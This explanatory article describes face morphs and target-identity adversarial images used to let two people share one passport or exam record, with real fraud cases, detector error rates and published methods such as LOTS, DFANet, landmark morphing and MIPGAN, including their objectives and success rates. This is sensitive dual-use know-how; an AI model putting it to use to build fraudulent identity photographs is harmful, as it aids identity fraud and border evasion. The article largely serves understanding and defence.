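# Target-identity adversarial images and face morphs: how they differ and why morphs are hard to detect

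## How can a submitted photograph give one identity to two people?

Passport offices, examination boards and employers use face photographs to tie names to people. They put a photograph on record once, and guards and machines compare people's faces with it for years afterwards. They assume that each record matches only one person's face. For passports, this assumption is official policy. In 2006 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets passport standards, called for a machine-checkable biometric feature to link each document to its rightful holder. The biometrics researcher Christoph Busch (2026), in *EINSTEIN Project*, sums up the principle as "one individual - one passport".

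Two kinds of doctored photograph can break that link. In both, the applicant (A) submits the photograph, and A's name goes on the record. The second user (B) later uses the record as if it were B's own. Papers on morphing call A the accomplice and B the criminal, and work on exam fraud calls B the imposter.

A target-identity image is a photograph of A altered so that it still looks like A to people, but a face recognition system matches it to B. It is a type of adversarial image, a picture optimised to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer.

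A morph is a face image blended from photographs of A and B. It resembles both of them, so people and machines may accept it as a photograph of either.

### From the application to the gate

Suppose A applies for a passport and supplies the photograph. Many countries still allow this, according to Biometric Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing*, a trade-press account of an EU-funded research project. The passport office then has no way of knowing the picture's history. An official judges by eye whether it shows A. A target-identity image should pass, because the face in it is A's. A morph passes if it looks enough like A, which may not require a close resemblance. Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), note that people who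 know both faces recognise the blend, while a viewer who knows neither takes it for another unfamiliar person.

Face recognition software may make a second check by comparing the new photograph with A's earlier ones, if A has held a passport before. It can also search the office's whole collection for the same face under another name. In an honest renewal, the search should return A's old photographs at the top of the list with very high scores. In an honest first application, it should return nothing that scores well. Ngan and Grother consider these searches promising for detecting morphs, particularly at renewal. But a first-time applicant has no earlier photograph on file, and some offices have no collection to search.

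The office then accepts the photograph and stores it as the reference for A's name, a step called enrolment. A passport carries the image itself on its chip. Other systems keep a numerical summary of the face in a database, as *Template Inversion Attack against Face Recognition Systems using 3D Face Reconstruction* (Shahreza and Marcel, 2023) describes.

Verification happens later, perhaps many times. At an automated gate, a camera photographs the traveller and software compares the live picture with the stored reference. At a staffed desk, a guard does the same by eye. Both checks establish only that the live face matches the reference. Nobody at the border normally re-examines whether the reference was an honest picture of A. If B's face matches it, B travels as A, on what Ngan and Grother call a "fraudulently obtained genuine" document. An inspector who examines the paper, printing and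 chip will find no signs of forgery, because the passport office produced the document.

### How a machine decides that two faces match

A face recognition system turns each face image into an embedding, a list of usually several hundred numbers. Developers train the system so that different photographs of one person produce similar embeddings and photographs of different people produce dissimilar ones. A similarity score measures how close two embeddings are. One common method scales each embedding to length 1, multiplies the two entry by entry, and adds up the products.

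In a simplified example with two numbers per face, one photograph of A gives (0.8, 0.6) and another gives (0.6, 0.8). Their score is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. A photograph of B gives (−0.6, 0.8), and its score against A's first photograph is 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. The operator picks a threshold, say 0.5, and the system declares a match for any score above it, so the two photographs of A match each other, but B's photograph doesn't match A's first. Each product has its own score scale, so a threshold from one system doesn't apply to another.

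Two errors are possible. In a false match, two different people score above the threshold. If a system compares 100,000 pairs of strangers and declares 100 of the pairs to be the same person, its false match rate is 0.1%. In a false non-match, two photographs of the same person score below the threshold. If 20 out of 1,000 travellers fail to match their own passport photographs, the false non-match rate is 2%. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate.

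The threshold is hard to set because people don't always match their own photographs well. Ngan and Grother list ageing, injury, plastic surgery and poor image quality among the things that lower the score, and a passport may be ten years old. Busy gates see many genuine travellers and few impostors, so their operators generally set the threshold low enough to avoid turning genuine travellers away. B can therefore clear the threshold against a doctored reference photograph without matching it as well as A would match a genuine one.

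When B passes on A's record, the system has technically made a false match. A low false match rate gives little protection against this, because testers usually measure the rate on random pairs of strangers. Busch (2025), in *Challenges for Face Recognition*, reproduces a test in which two commercial algorithms compared NIST's Mei Ngan with her twin sister. Both declared a match, with scores that pairs of different people reach less than once in about two million comparisons. The twins' resemblance is natural, but someone makes a target-identity image or a morph deliberately to produce a false match.

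### The errors of a detector

A morph detector is a separate piece of software that scores how likely a photograph is to be a morph and flags it if the score exceeds the detector's own threshold. Single-image detection uses only the suspect photograph, while differential detection compares it with a trusted photograph of the person present. An office that has just received a first application generally has to rely on single-image detection. Both methods are available at a border gate, where a camera has just photographed the traveller, as Marija Ivanovska of the University of Ljubljana explained at a May 2026 workshop covered in Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*.

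A morph detector can also make two kinds of error. Its miss rate is the share of morphs that it passes as genuine, and its false alarm rate is the share of genuine photographs that it flags as morphs. Suppose a tester gives a detector 200 morphs and 1,000 genuine photographs. If the detector passes 56 of the morphs and flags 10 of the genuine photographs, its miss rate is 28% and its false alarm rate is 1%. The technical literature abbreviates the miss rate as MACER and the false alarm rate as BSCER, and older reports use APCER and BPCER for the same rates.

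Those example figures are close to the current state of the art. At the same workshop, Ngan said that one of the leading differential detectors would catch roughly 72% of morphs while falsely flagging one genuine photo in a hundred, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. Whether that is good enough depends on how common morphs are, which the test does not measure. At a border post with 10,000 travellers a day, 5 of whom carry a morph, the detector would catch 3 or 4 of them and also stop about 100 honest people, so only about one flag in 29 would be correct. With 50 morphs a day and the same detector setting, more than one flag in four would be correct.

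Staff have to investigate each of those flags. Ngan and Grother describe a passport agency that sets the detector's threshold high enough for its review team to handle each day's false alarms, and accepts that more morphs get through. They also describe using a lower threshold in places where the risk of fraud is higher, which catches more morphs but sends more honest applicants for a second look. An agency needs some idea of how many morphs it receives to choose sensibly between the two.

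### Why doctor the reference rather than the live face?

B could try to pass as A by wearing a mask or holding a picture up to the camera. Both methods are risky because B must use them in front of equipment that the authority controls, often with a guard present, and repeat the attempt at every crossing.

Crude attempts leave traces even without a guard. The Australian Department of Home Affairs runs a phone app that some travellers use to apply for permission to enter the country, and it asks for a live picture of the applicant. *Operational Experiences with Biometric Attack Detection*, a conference talk by Prince, a department official, includes examples of people who pointed the phone at a face on a monitor. Reflections, stray computer icons and the screen's line patterns revealed the attempts.

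The reference photograph is easier to attack. Where applicants supply their own photographs, A can prepare one in private, take as long as necessary, and needs it to be accepted only once. The authority then vouches for it, for up to ten years with many passports, and B can walk up to the camera with a bare face. *Robustness of Morphing Attack Detection to Compression* (Marriott, 2025) describes two steps: the accomplice gets the morphed image into a genuine document, and the attacker then uses the document to get in. The accomplice, A, also runs less risk than a forger would, because A has applied under A's own name with a picture that looks like A, and so keeps what the University of Reading's *The Morphing Attack* calls "plausible deniability".

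The attack works only if A controls the photograph until it is submitted. Ngan and Grother therefore consider trusted capture, in which the authority takes the picture itself or receives it directly from equipment it trusts, one of the most effective defences.

### Where the two ideas came from

*The Magic Passport* (Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni, 2014) introduced morphing to the academic literature as an attack on passports. Its abstract is written as a fairy tale. A criminal (B) sees an advertisement for cheap flights to the place of his dreams, but the police want him and his own passport would get him arrested. He phones a good friend (A), and the solution is a passport in A's name with a photograph that matches them both.

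The target-identity image came later, in 2020, and arose from fraud involving the admit cards that candidates show at examinations. Fraudsters were already putting blended photographs of the candidate and a hired imposter on these cards so that the imposter could take the examination. Then examination centres began to replace the human check with automatic face recognition, so the photograph no longer had to resemble the imposter to a person. It could look like the real candidate to anyone who checked the application, and still produce an embedding that matched the imposter's at the examination centre.

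A guard who compares B with a target-identity image sees a photograph of somebody else, unless A and B look alike, so the image suits places where only a machine checks B's identity. A morph can also be used where a guard does the checking.

### Morphs in real passports

German federal police found the first known case in 2013, when a traveller presented a British passport with a morphed photograph laid over the original. This was still conventional forgery, since the morph had never been through enrolment.

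In a widely cited case from September 2018, an activist from the German art collective Peng! applied for a passport at a Berlin government office with a photograph that blended her face equally with that of Federica Mogherini, then the European Union's foreign policy chief. She received a genuine German passport. "Officials didn't mention fraud at any point," she told Vice. This showed that a morph could pass enrolment even in a country with careful procedures. It did not test whether the second person could travel on the passport, because Mogherini never tried to.

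Smugglers soon carried out the full scheme. According to *Morphing Attack Detection* (Busch, 2023), Slovenian police reported in September 2021 that they had detected more than 40 morphing cases at Ljubljana airport in twelve months. Albanian citizens were buying a Slovenian passport and an itinerary to Canada via Vienna and Warsaw. Busch told Science Norway, in *Manipulated photos enable two people to use the same passport*, that the photograph blended the Albanian traveller (B) with the passport's Slovenian owner (A). Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics, but measures are improving* (2022) reports further details from a 2022 conference talk by Matjaž Torkar of Slovenia's interior ministry. The travellers wanted refugee status in Canada and had paid between 15,000 and 30,000 euros each. The affair came to light in 2020, when several passengers on one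 flight were caught. They had already passed through automated gates, and it took an alert Polish border guard to stop one of them.

More recent cases are harder to interpret. Prince describes applications to the Australian app in which the inner part of each traveller's face appeared inside the head of the same man in a yellow shirt. His department suspects morphing with generative AI but cannot be certain, because it does not have the original pictures. If the suspicion is right, these blends replaced the live picture and were compared with the passport photograph, whereas in the Slovenian scheme the blend was the reference.

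### How common is it?

Nobody knows how common morphs are. Ngan and Grother call their prevalence "unknown and difficult to quantify without technical means for detection", and say that the cases found so far were discovered through ordinary border and immigration work. When asked how frequent the attacks are, Busch said the question "is impossible to answer", according to Biometric Update's *EAB examines biometric enrollment integrity protections against face morphing*.

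Existing counts of morphs differ widely. Science Norway reports that border inspectors have found more than 1,000 morphed passports around Europe. In the EU project's survey of 20 agencies in 19 countries, about half had never found a morph and the rest had found between one and five, which makes at most about 50 cases. The Slovenian airport police alone had nearly that many in a year. At a NIST conference, 10 of 112 people who answered a survey said they had seen more than 200 morphing incidents in 2024, and another 6 had seen at least 50. These answers add up to over 2,300 incidents in one year, although several respondents may have counted the same ones, and people who attend a conference on face recognition are not a random sample.

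These figures would be compatible if morphs clustered on a few smuggling routes and most agencies had no tool for finding them. The agencies in the EU survey had found most of their cases by eye. A morph that fooled both the gate and the guard would not appear in any of these counts, so they are at best a lower bound.

Examination impersonation does happen, and US prosecutors charged a group of Chinese nationals with it in 2015, but there seems to be no published case in which police, a passport office or an examination board found a target-identity image in a genuine record. The closest evidence comes from *AdvFaceGAN* (Huang, Yang and Wang, 2025), which tested adversarial faces on three commercial face recognition services but used no identity documents. The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that nobody has used the method, because people caught most of the known morphs by noticing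 that a face and a photograph did not quite match, and nobody can notice this when only a machine checks B.

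## How is a target-identity adversarial image made?

The attacker starts with a genuine photograph of A and searches for the change to its pixels that brings its embedding closest to B's while remaining too faint for a person to notice. This is an optimisation problem, and the published methods differ in how they search and in whether they assume that the attacker can inspect the recogniser that will check the photograph.

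### The objective

To a computer, a photograph is a long list of numbers, usually between 0 and 255, that give the brightness of each colour at each point. Let *a* be A's photograph, *b* a photograph of B, and *δ* the change to A's photograph, which is a list of the same length. Let *F* be the recogniser, which turns an image into an embedding, and *D* the distance between two embeddings. Zhong and Deng (2020), in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attack against Deep Face Recognition*, state the problem in essentially this form:

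minimise *D*( *F*(*a* + *δ*), *F*(*b*) ) over *δ*, with |*δᵢ*| < *ε* for every *i*

Here *F*(*a* + *δ*) is the embedding of the altered photograph and *F*(*b*) is B's embedding. The condition on the right keeps the change to each number below a limit, *ε*. Zhong and Deng allowed changes of up to 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, or about 4% of the range.

For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2*s*, where *s* is the similarity score, so reducing the distance raises the score. With a threshold of 0.5, the attacker only has to bring the distance between the two embeddings below 1.

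The name "target identity attack" comes from *Target identity attacks on facial recognition systems* (Chhabra, Banati and colleagues, 2020), which penalises changes to the photograph instead of strictly limiting them. If *p* is the altered photograph, the method minimises the sum ‖*p* − *a*‖ + *D*(*F*(*p*), *F*(*b*)). The first term grows as the picture differs more from A's photograph, and the second grows as its embedding differs more from B's. The strict limit rules out a large change to any one pixel, but the penalty allows one if the rest of the picture hardly changes.

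Neither formula contains A's embedding, so if the attack fully succeeds, the recogniser will match the picture to B and may well not match it to A. Huang and colleagues add a term for A so that the image matches both people.

### Why small changes can move an embedding far

*Attacks on State-of-the-Art Face Recognition using Attentional Adversarial Attack Generative Network* (Song, Wu and Yang, 2018) repeats an explanation that Ian Goodfellow and his co-workers gave in 2014: neural networks respond roughly linearly to small changes in their input, and images contain a very large number of inputs.

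As a simplified example, consider a face image of 112 by 112 pixels in three colours, which contains 37,632 numbers. Suppose that raising any one of them by 1 moves a particular entry of the embedding by 0.000002, up for some numbers and down for others. Changing one number by 10 then moves the entry by 0.00002, which is negligible. But an attacker who knows the direction of each effect can change every number by 10 in whichever direction raises the entry. Together, these changes raise it by 37,632 × 0.00002, or about 0.75, which is a large shift in an embedding of length 1.

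Random noise of the same strength would have almost no effect, because its upward and downward pushes mostly cancel. The typical shift would be about 0.004. A recogniser can therefore handle a grainy photograph well and still fail on an adversarial one that looks no worse.

The arithmetic makes this look easier than it is, because real recognisers are only approximately linear and the attacker has to move hundreds of entries at once. Training still doesn't remove the weakness, because developers train recognisers on ordinary photographs. These vary in pose, lighting and age, but almost never contain a coordinated change to tens of thousands of pixels.

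### Imitating B's features with gradients

Early attacks on neural networks targeted classifiers, which choose an answer from a fixed list. An attacker could pick a wrong answer from the list and raise its probability. Most face recognition systems compare embeddings instead of choosing from a list, because they must handle people who were not in the training data. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (Rozsa, Günther and Boult, 2016) adapted the attack to these systems with a method called "layerwise origin-target synthesis" (LOTS).

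LOTS calculates the gradient of ½‖*t* − *F*(*x*)‖² with respect to *x*, where *x* is the current picture, *F*(*x*) is its embedding, and *t* is the embedding that the attacker wants to imitate. The gradient has one entry for each number in the picture. Each entry is the rate at which half the squared distance between the embeddings would grow if that number rose. Moving the pixels slightly in the opposite direction brings the embedding closer to *t*. Because the recogniser is only roughly linear, the gradient's direction changes as the picture changes, so LOTS recalculates it after each small step and stops when the embedding is close enough to count as a match.

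Rozsa and colleagues took one photograph of each of 12 celebrities and tried to make it pass as each of the 2,622 people in a public face collection, which meant more than 31,000 attempts against each system. With thresholds that falsely accept one stranger in a thousand, the attack succeeded for every target on the two systems that compared embeddings. It succeeded for about 98% of targets on a classifier built from the same network. The more accurate of the two embedding systems could be fooled with fainter changes.

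The altered pictures stayed close to the originals. Rozsa and colleagues measured this with a structural similarity score, on which 1 means identical, because they considered plain pixel differences a poor guide to what people notice. For the six celebrities from outside the face collection, average scores on the embedding systems ranged from 0.987 to 0.996. Hugh Laurie's distinctive face needed more visible changes than most, while Halle Berry's and Ewan McGregor's needed less visible ones.

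These results are the best case for an attacker. Rozsa and colleagues had full access to the recogniser. They made the image using a target embedding averaged over as many as 50 photographs, then measured success against that same embedding. An enrolled image would instead have to match a new photograph of B, possibly taken years later in different light.

### Training a network to make the change

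Gradient methods run a new optimization for every picture. An attacker can instead do most of the computation in advance by training a second neural network, called a generator, that takes in a photograph and outputs an altered version.

Song and colleagues make these images with A3GN, a generative adversarial network. In such a network, a generator produces pictures and a discriminator learns to tell them from real photographs. As both improve, the generator's pictures become harder to distinguish from real ones. A3GN adds a face recogniser. During training, the generator incurs a penalty when the recogniser places its picture far from B, and another when the original photograph cannot be reconstructed from the altered one. The second penalty preserves much of A's appearance.

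The test used ArcFace, a face recogniser, and photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard collection of about 13,000 pictures from the web. None of the original photographs matched the target person. After alteration, 99.6% did, and the average similarity score rose from 0.03 to 0.56, above the 0.45 needed for a match. When Song and colleagues compared the altered pictures with a second photograph of the target, which the generator had not received, 98.9% still matched. This is some evidence that an altered picture can match photographs of B in general, at least on a recogniser that the attacker knows. The average score between each altered picture and its own original was only 0.16, so ArcFace no longer recognised the picture as A.

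A3GN's changes were more visible than those made by LOTS. Only about 5% of its pictures scored above 0.9 for structural similarity to the original, on a measure closely related to the one that Rozsa and colleagues used. Song and colleagues call the changes "quasi-imperceptible" and doubt that the measure reflects human judgement, but they also observe that the nose and eyes shift slightly towards the target's. Each trained version of A3GN can imitate only one target person, so a different B requires retraining. AdvFaces, published in 2019, is a generator of the same kind.

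### When the attacker cannot inspect the recogniser

All the success rates so far come from white-box tests, in which the attacker has the recogniser's internal parameters and can use them to calculate gradients. A passport applicant or examination candidate normally wouldn't have those parameters and would need a black-box attack. Some black-box attacks submit many trial images and track how the recogniser's output changes, but Zhong and Deng point out that the operator can detect this fairly easily. An enrolment office also doesn't let applicants try repeatedly and see a score each time.

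Alternatively, the attacker can build an image using a surrogate, a recogniser they can inspect, and hope that the image also fools the real one. If it does, the attack is said to transfer.

Chhabra and colleagues studied both conditions for examination fraud, with real cases in mind. In one, a gang arrested in Jodhpur, India, in 2018 had employed 20 subject experts to sit entrance examinations for paying candidates. In their scenario, the examination centre's software compares the registration photograph, which is the target-identity image, first with the person who turns up and then with the photograph on the admit card.

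The experiment used 3,000 pairs of photographs from LFW, each pair showing two different people. One photograph in each pair was altered to imitate the other, with VGGFace and ResNet50 each used in turn as the surrogate recogniser. The chapter, in Peterson and Shenoi, *Advances in Digital Forensics XVI*, gives the average distance to B's embedding before and after the attack. Distance is 1 minus the similarity score, so lower values mean a closer match.

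| Surrogate | Recogniser tested | Distance to B before | Distance to B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | ResNet50 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| VGGFace | VGGFace | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| ResNet50 | VGGFace | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| VGGFace | ResNet50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |

The attack removed more than 80% of the distance when the surrogate and the tested recogniser were the same, but 26% in one direction and 14% in the other when they differed. Chhabra and colleagues call the results good in both conditions, which seems generous for the second. They don't report how many images crossed a match threshold, so we can't tell from the averages how many imposters would have been accepted. They measured each image against the same photograph of B that they had used to make it. They print examples that look like A, but did not test them on human viewers.

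A second experiment was meant to show that recognisers are poor at spotting impersonators. It used photographs from Disguised Faces in the Wild, a collection that includes people impersonating others, and the chapter describes no adversarial changes to those photographs. The result is therefore about lookalikes and disguises, and is little evidence about target-identity images.

Transfer is difficult because two recognisers can give the same results on almost every ordinary photograph and still respond differently to unusual changes. How each one turns pixels into an embedding depends on its training pictures, structure and training objective. Some small changes to an image shift the embedding in similar ways across many recognisers, while others have that effect on only one. An attack that only minimises the distance on the surrogate will use both kinds, and the second kind doesn't help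 against other recognisers.

A picture altered to match B on one recogniser can still match A on another. In a black-box test, Song and colleagues made altered pictures using ArcFace and tested them on three other recognisers. The average score against B rose by 0.53 on ArcFace, but by only 0.30, 0.11 and 0.08 on the others. The altered pictures' average score against A's original photographs was 0.16 on ArcFace and 0.41, 0.59 and 0.58 on the others. The last two scores are above the 0.45 threshold that Song and colleagues used, so those two recognisers would, on average, still have recognised A.

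So a second recogniser may treat a target-identity image as an ordinary, slightly noisy photograph of A. If the gate uses that recogniser, B will not match and the attack will fail. Passports are especially hard to attack this way because border authorities in many countries may check the same photograph with different software over ten years. If an examination board uses one recogniser for a few weeks, the attacker has to fool only that one.

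### Making images that transfer

To improve transfer, Zhong and Deng first compared two kinds of objective, one that aims for a wrong answer in a classifier's list and one that imitates B's embedding. The second transferred better. Between one pair of recognisers, for example, it succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 32% for the first. Their explanation is that recognisers trained on different people have different lists but arrange faces in more similar ways.

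Zhong and Deng's method, DFANet, makes the search less dependent on the peculiarities of the surrogate. At every step, it switches off a random selection of the surrogate's internal signals, so each step is calculated on a slightly different recogniser. Changes to the image that rely on one internal route soon stop working, so the search favours changes that work on most of the variants. These are more likely to work on an unfamiliar recogniser too. Zhong and Deng combined DFANet with older techniques based on the same idea, such as randomly shifting and rotating the picture during the search, or using several surrogates at once.

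The experiments used 10,000 pairs, pairing each of 100 source photographs with each of 100 targets. The recognisers' thresholds were set to accept one stranger in a thousand. The four recognisers in the main test had the same structure but were trained on different pictures. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across the twelve combinations of surrogate and tested recogniser.

| Method | Lowest transfer rate | Highest transfer rate |
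|---|---|---|
| Basic gradient attack on embeddings | 5% | 66% |
| The same attack with DFANet | 26% | 92% |
| DFANet with varied pictures and smoothed steps | 64% | 97% |

How well the images transferred depended heavily on the surrogate. With the basic attack, images built on a recogniser trained on about half a million pictures fooled one trained on several million only 5% of the time, while images built on the latter fooled the former 36% of the time. Images that transferred better also ended up further from B on the surrogate itself, because they no longer exploited its particular weaknesses.

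Zhong and Deng then tested images on Face++, a commercial service. They built the images using three surrogates together, without submitting any trial images to the service. At the service's threshold for one false match in 1,000, 84% to 88% of the images matched the target, depending on the surrogates. At the threshold for one in 100,000, 57% to 74% did. The older techniques alone had reached 52% to 69% at that stricter threshold, so DFANet added only a modest improvement here.

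They also altered about 4,000 pictures in LFW and tested four commercial services on them. The services' accuracy fell from 97–99.5% to 69–74%. This drop doesn't measure how often impersonation succeeded, because half of the pairs show the same person twice, and in those pairs the alteration was meant to prevent a match.

DFANet is evidence against the argument that keeping the recogniser secret protects an office. But its success rates were measured on digital files sent directly to the recogniser, and printing or compression can disturb the fine pattern of changes. The recognisers and services tested also date from 2020 or earlier.

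### Faces generated from B alone

A newer method doesn't use A's photograph. In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) start from a photograph of B and generate an artificial face that looks like someone else but still matches B. They can choose a broad trait for the new face, such as a different gender or skin colour. The result is not a target-identity image in the sense used here, because it doesn't show any particular applicant. A could submit it as a picture of A only if the face happened to resemble A.

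Embeddings of length 1 lie on the surface of a sphere in *d*-dimensional space, where *d* is the number of entries in the embedding. Kim and colleagues propose that the embeddings of faces with a common trait, such as male faces, largely fill a smaller sphere within this one that spans only *k* dimensions. To make the image, they find the point on the smaller sphere nearest to B's embedding, then turn it into a picture with a network that reconstructs faces from embeddings.

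The average squared similarity score between a randomly chosen embedding and its nearest point on the smaller sphere is *k*/*d*. With *d* = 512 and *k* = 128, the typical score is √(128/512) = 0.5. Kim and colleagues give about 0.34 as the match threshold for many recognisers, so a face with the chosen trait will usually score high enough to pass. The region that a recogniser accepts as B therefore contains faces that no person would mistake for B. Raising the threshold shrinks this region but also causes more genuine users to be rejected.

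In the main test against Amazon's face comparison service, the method succeeded in up to 94% of cases at the default threshold of 0.8 on the service's confidence scale. At 0.99, which Amazon recommends for law enforcement, the best rate was 13.7%. On another set of celebrity photographs, the best rates at the two thresholds were 99% and 41%. For these results, Kim and colleagues sent the service one batch of 100 comparisons for each target, all chosen in advance, and used the returned scores. Without those scores, the rates in the main test ranged from almost zero to 48% at the default threshold.

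They also tried the scheme on real dating apps. They made artificial faces from their own selfies, registered them as profile pictures, and passed the live face check with their own faces, in some cases with a profile picture of a different gender. This resembles B's use of a doctored record, except that no official had compared the profile picture with an applicant.

For comparison, Kim and colleagues tested a recent method that alters an existing photograph using a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. The images were built on surrogate models, without feedback from the service, and matched the target 30% of the time at Amazon's default threshold and 3.4% at 0.99. Of all these results, this one comes closest to an applicant's position, because the attacker alters one person's photograph to match another person on a current commercial product that the attacker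 cannot inspect. Such an attacker would usually fail at the stricter threshold, and might not find out until B stood in front of the camera.

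## How is a morph made?

The oldest way to make a morph is to warp two photographs until the faces have the same shape, then average their colours. This uses no recogniser or neural network. Film-makers used the technique long before anyone applied it to passports. Teaching notes from CSAIL, MIT's computer science laboratory, give Michael Jackson's 1991 video *Black or White* as an example. In newer methods, a neural network generates the face, and several of these methods do use a recogniser.

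### The landmark method

Photographs of two people rarely line up. If A's eyes sit a little higher in the frame than B's, a plain average of the two pictures shows four faint eyes. Making a morph therefore requires aligning the faces before averaging the colours.

The alignment starts from landmarks, which are points that every face has, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. A person can mark them by hand, or software can find them. Ferrara and Franco (2022), in *Morph Creation and Vulnerability of Face Recognition Systems to Morphing*, set out the rest of the method. Let *uᵢ* be the position of a landmark in A's photograph and *vᵢ* its position in B's. The morph places that landmark at

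*rᵢ* = (1 − *w*) *uᵢ* + *w* *vᵢ*

where *w* is the warping weight. If the corner of the mouth is at (100, 200) in A's photograph and (110, 190) in B's, a weight of 0.5 puts it at (105, 195).

This fixes only a few dozen points, and the method has to place every pixel. It joins neighbouring landmarks with lines, so that the same pattern of triangles covers both photographs and the morph. Each point in the morph then has a counterpart in each photograph. For example, a point halfway along one side of a triangle corresponds to the point halfway along the same side in A's photograph and in B's. Call the two counterparts of a point *p* in the morph *p*₁ (in A's photograph, *a*) and *p*₂ (in B's photograph, *b*). The morph's colour at *p* is

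*M*(*p*) = (1 − *c*) *a*(*p*₁) + *c* *b*(*p*₂)

where *c* is the blending weight. If a point on the cheek has a brightness of 180 in A's photograph and 120 in B's, a weight of 0.5 gives 150.

Neither formula contains an embedding, so someone making a landmark morph needs only a photograph of each person. They don't need to know anything about the recogniser that will check the result, or rely on an attack transferring from a surrogate. The morph isn't guaranteed to match either person, but it often matches both. Ferrara and Franco tested three commercial recognisers, set to accept one stranger in a thousand, on four collections of landmark morphs. On average, the recognisers matched between 55% and 95% of the digital morphs to both people, depending on the collection.

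### Weighting the morph towards A

Much of that variation comes from the weights. A weight below 0.5 favours A. With both weights at 0.3, the corner of the mouth in the example moves to (103, 197) and the cheek's brightness becomes 162, both closer to A's. A morph like this is easier to pass off as a photograph of A, but it contains less of B for the recogniser to match. In the largest of the collections with live-style test pictures, the three recognisers matched 80% of the equally weighted morphs to both people, but 32% of those weighted at 0.3.

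Most early work used a single weight for shape and colour. *Decoupling texture blending and shape warping in face morphing* (Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni, 2019) gave each its own weight to find out which one recognisers respond to. Ferrara and Franco later reported results for three commercial recognisers, using 560 morphs for each combination of weights. The table gives the average share of morphs that matched both people for the most extreme combinations of weights.

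| | A's colours only (*c* = 0) | Equal mix of colours (*c* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| A's face shape (*w* = 0) | 1.1% | 78.5% |
| Shape halfway between A and B (*w* = 0.5) | 3.1% | 94.2% |

The top left cell is A's own photograph. Bending it halfway towards B's shape has almost no effect, and most of the change comes from mixing in B's colours. "Colour" here includes the fine shading of the skin, eyes and eyebrows, and the recognisers evidently depend on it far more than on the outline of the features. Ferrara and Franco cite psychological studies that found the same tendency in people.

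### What averaging leaves behind

Landmarks usually cover the eyes, nose, mouth and chin, but not the hair, ears or clothes. Those regions stay unaligned, so averaging produces a ghost, such as a second hairline showing faintly through the first. Slightly misplaced landmarks cause smaller faults inside the face, including doubled edges and two sets of reflections in the iris.

Some methods avoid the large ghosts by morphing only the inner face and keeping the hair and background of one original photograph. This can leave a visible edge where the two skin tones meet. Retouching by hand can remove more faults, although Ferrara and Franco say it takes practice. Retouching matters mainly for human viewers, since the recognisers matched 59% of the retouched morphs to both people, compared with 54% of those corrected automatically.

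Averaging also blurs fine detail, because one person's pores and eyelashes don't line up with the other's. Kabbani, Raja and colleagues measured this in *StableMorph* (2025) with standard image-quality software. In one collection, genuine portraits had an average sharpness score of 96, while morphs of the same people made by two landmark methods scored 20 and 40. The gap was smaller in a second collection, where genuine photographs scored 68 and morphs by both methods scored 44.

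Still, a carefully made landmark morph may have few visible flaws. In one example from *Validation-Guided Prompt Selection for Differential Morphing Attack Detection* (2026), an AI model prompted to look for blending faults and uneven skin texture gave a landmark morph and a genuine photograph the same risk rating, 5 out of 100.

### Averaging inside a generator

To avoid ghosts altogether, researchers turned to generative networks, which draw a complete new face. The network's generator turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a picture. Similar codes produce similar pictures, and the set of all possible codes is called the latent space. To make a morph, a program finds one code that reproduces A's photograph and another that reproduces B's, averages them, and has the generator draw the face for the average. Because this face comes from a single code, it has one hairline and one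 pair of irises.

MorGAN, the first such method, appeared in 2018. Its pictures measured only 64 by 64 pixels, narrower than the 90 pixels that passport standards require between the eyes. A later version used StyleGAN, a much more powerful face generator, and produced sharp pictures of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

These morphs looked clean but often lost one of the identities. Zhang, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), some of whom had developed the StyleGAN version, report in *MIPGAN* that only about half of that version's morphs matched a photograph of a contributing person. Otroshi Shahreza, Colbois and Marcel offer a convincing explanation in *On the Generation of Face Morphs by Inversion of Optimal Morph Embeddings*. A latent code describes everything in the picture, including pose, lighting, hair and expression. The halfway code therefore produces a picture that resembles both originals overall,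 but the features that identify a person won't necessarily end up halfway too.

The choice of latent space matters for the same reason. StyleGAN has a restricted space, which always yields a plausible face, and a larger one, which can reproduce a particular face more closely. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues tested morphs from both spaces on two recognisers and two photograph collections. Between 1% and 10% of the morphs from the restricted space matched both people, compared with 60% to 72% of those from the larger one.

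MIPGAN addresses the lost identities by bringing in a recogniser. It starts from the average of the two latent codes and then adjusts the code to reduce a combined penalty. One part of the penalty grows as the picture departs from the look of the two originals. Another part measures identity:

½ [ (1 − *s*₁) + (1 − *s*₂) ]

where *s*₁ is the morph's similarity score against A and *s*₂ its score against B. A morph that scores 0.5 against each person has a penalty of 0.5. The recogniser that supplies the scores is ArcFace, the one that Song and colleagues used for A3GN. This resembles the search for a target-identity image, except that it aims at two people and changes the code for a whole face instead of adding a faint pattern to an existing photograph.

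Zhang and colleagues' results, which Ferrara and Franco reproduce, show how much this helped. On one recogniser, 65% of the plain StyleGAN morphs matched both people, compared with 93% to 94% for the two versions of MIPGAN and 100% for the landmark morphs. MIPGAN therefore did nearly as well as landmark morphing, and its main advantage was that nobody had to retouch the pictures. Kabbani and colleagues describe morphs from the first version of MIPGAN as washed out and grainy on close inspection, with shadows, and Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues often saw blurred areas around the edge of the face in MIPGAN morphs.

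### Diffusion morphs

Diffusion models have since replaced these generators in much of the research. The simplest diffusion methods work the same way. MorDIFF, published in 2023, encodes the two photographs, averages the codes and decodes the result, without using a face recogniser. In tests by Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues, 75% to 90% of its morphs matched both people, a far higher share than with plain StyleGAN averaging.

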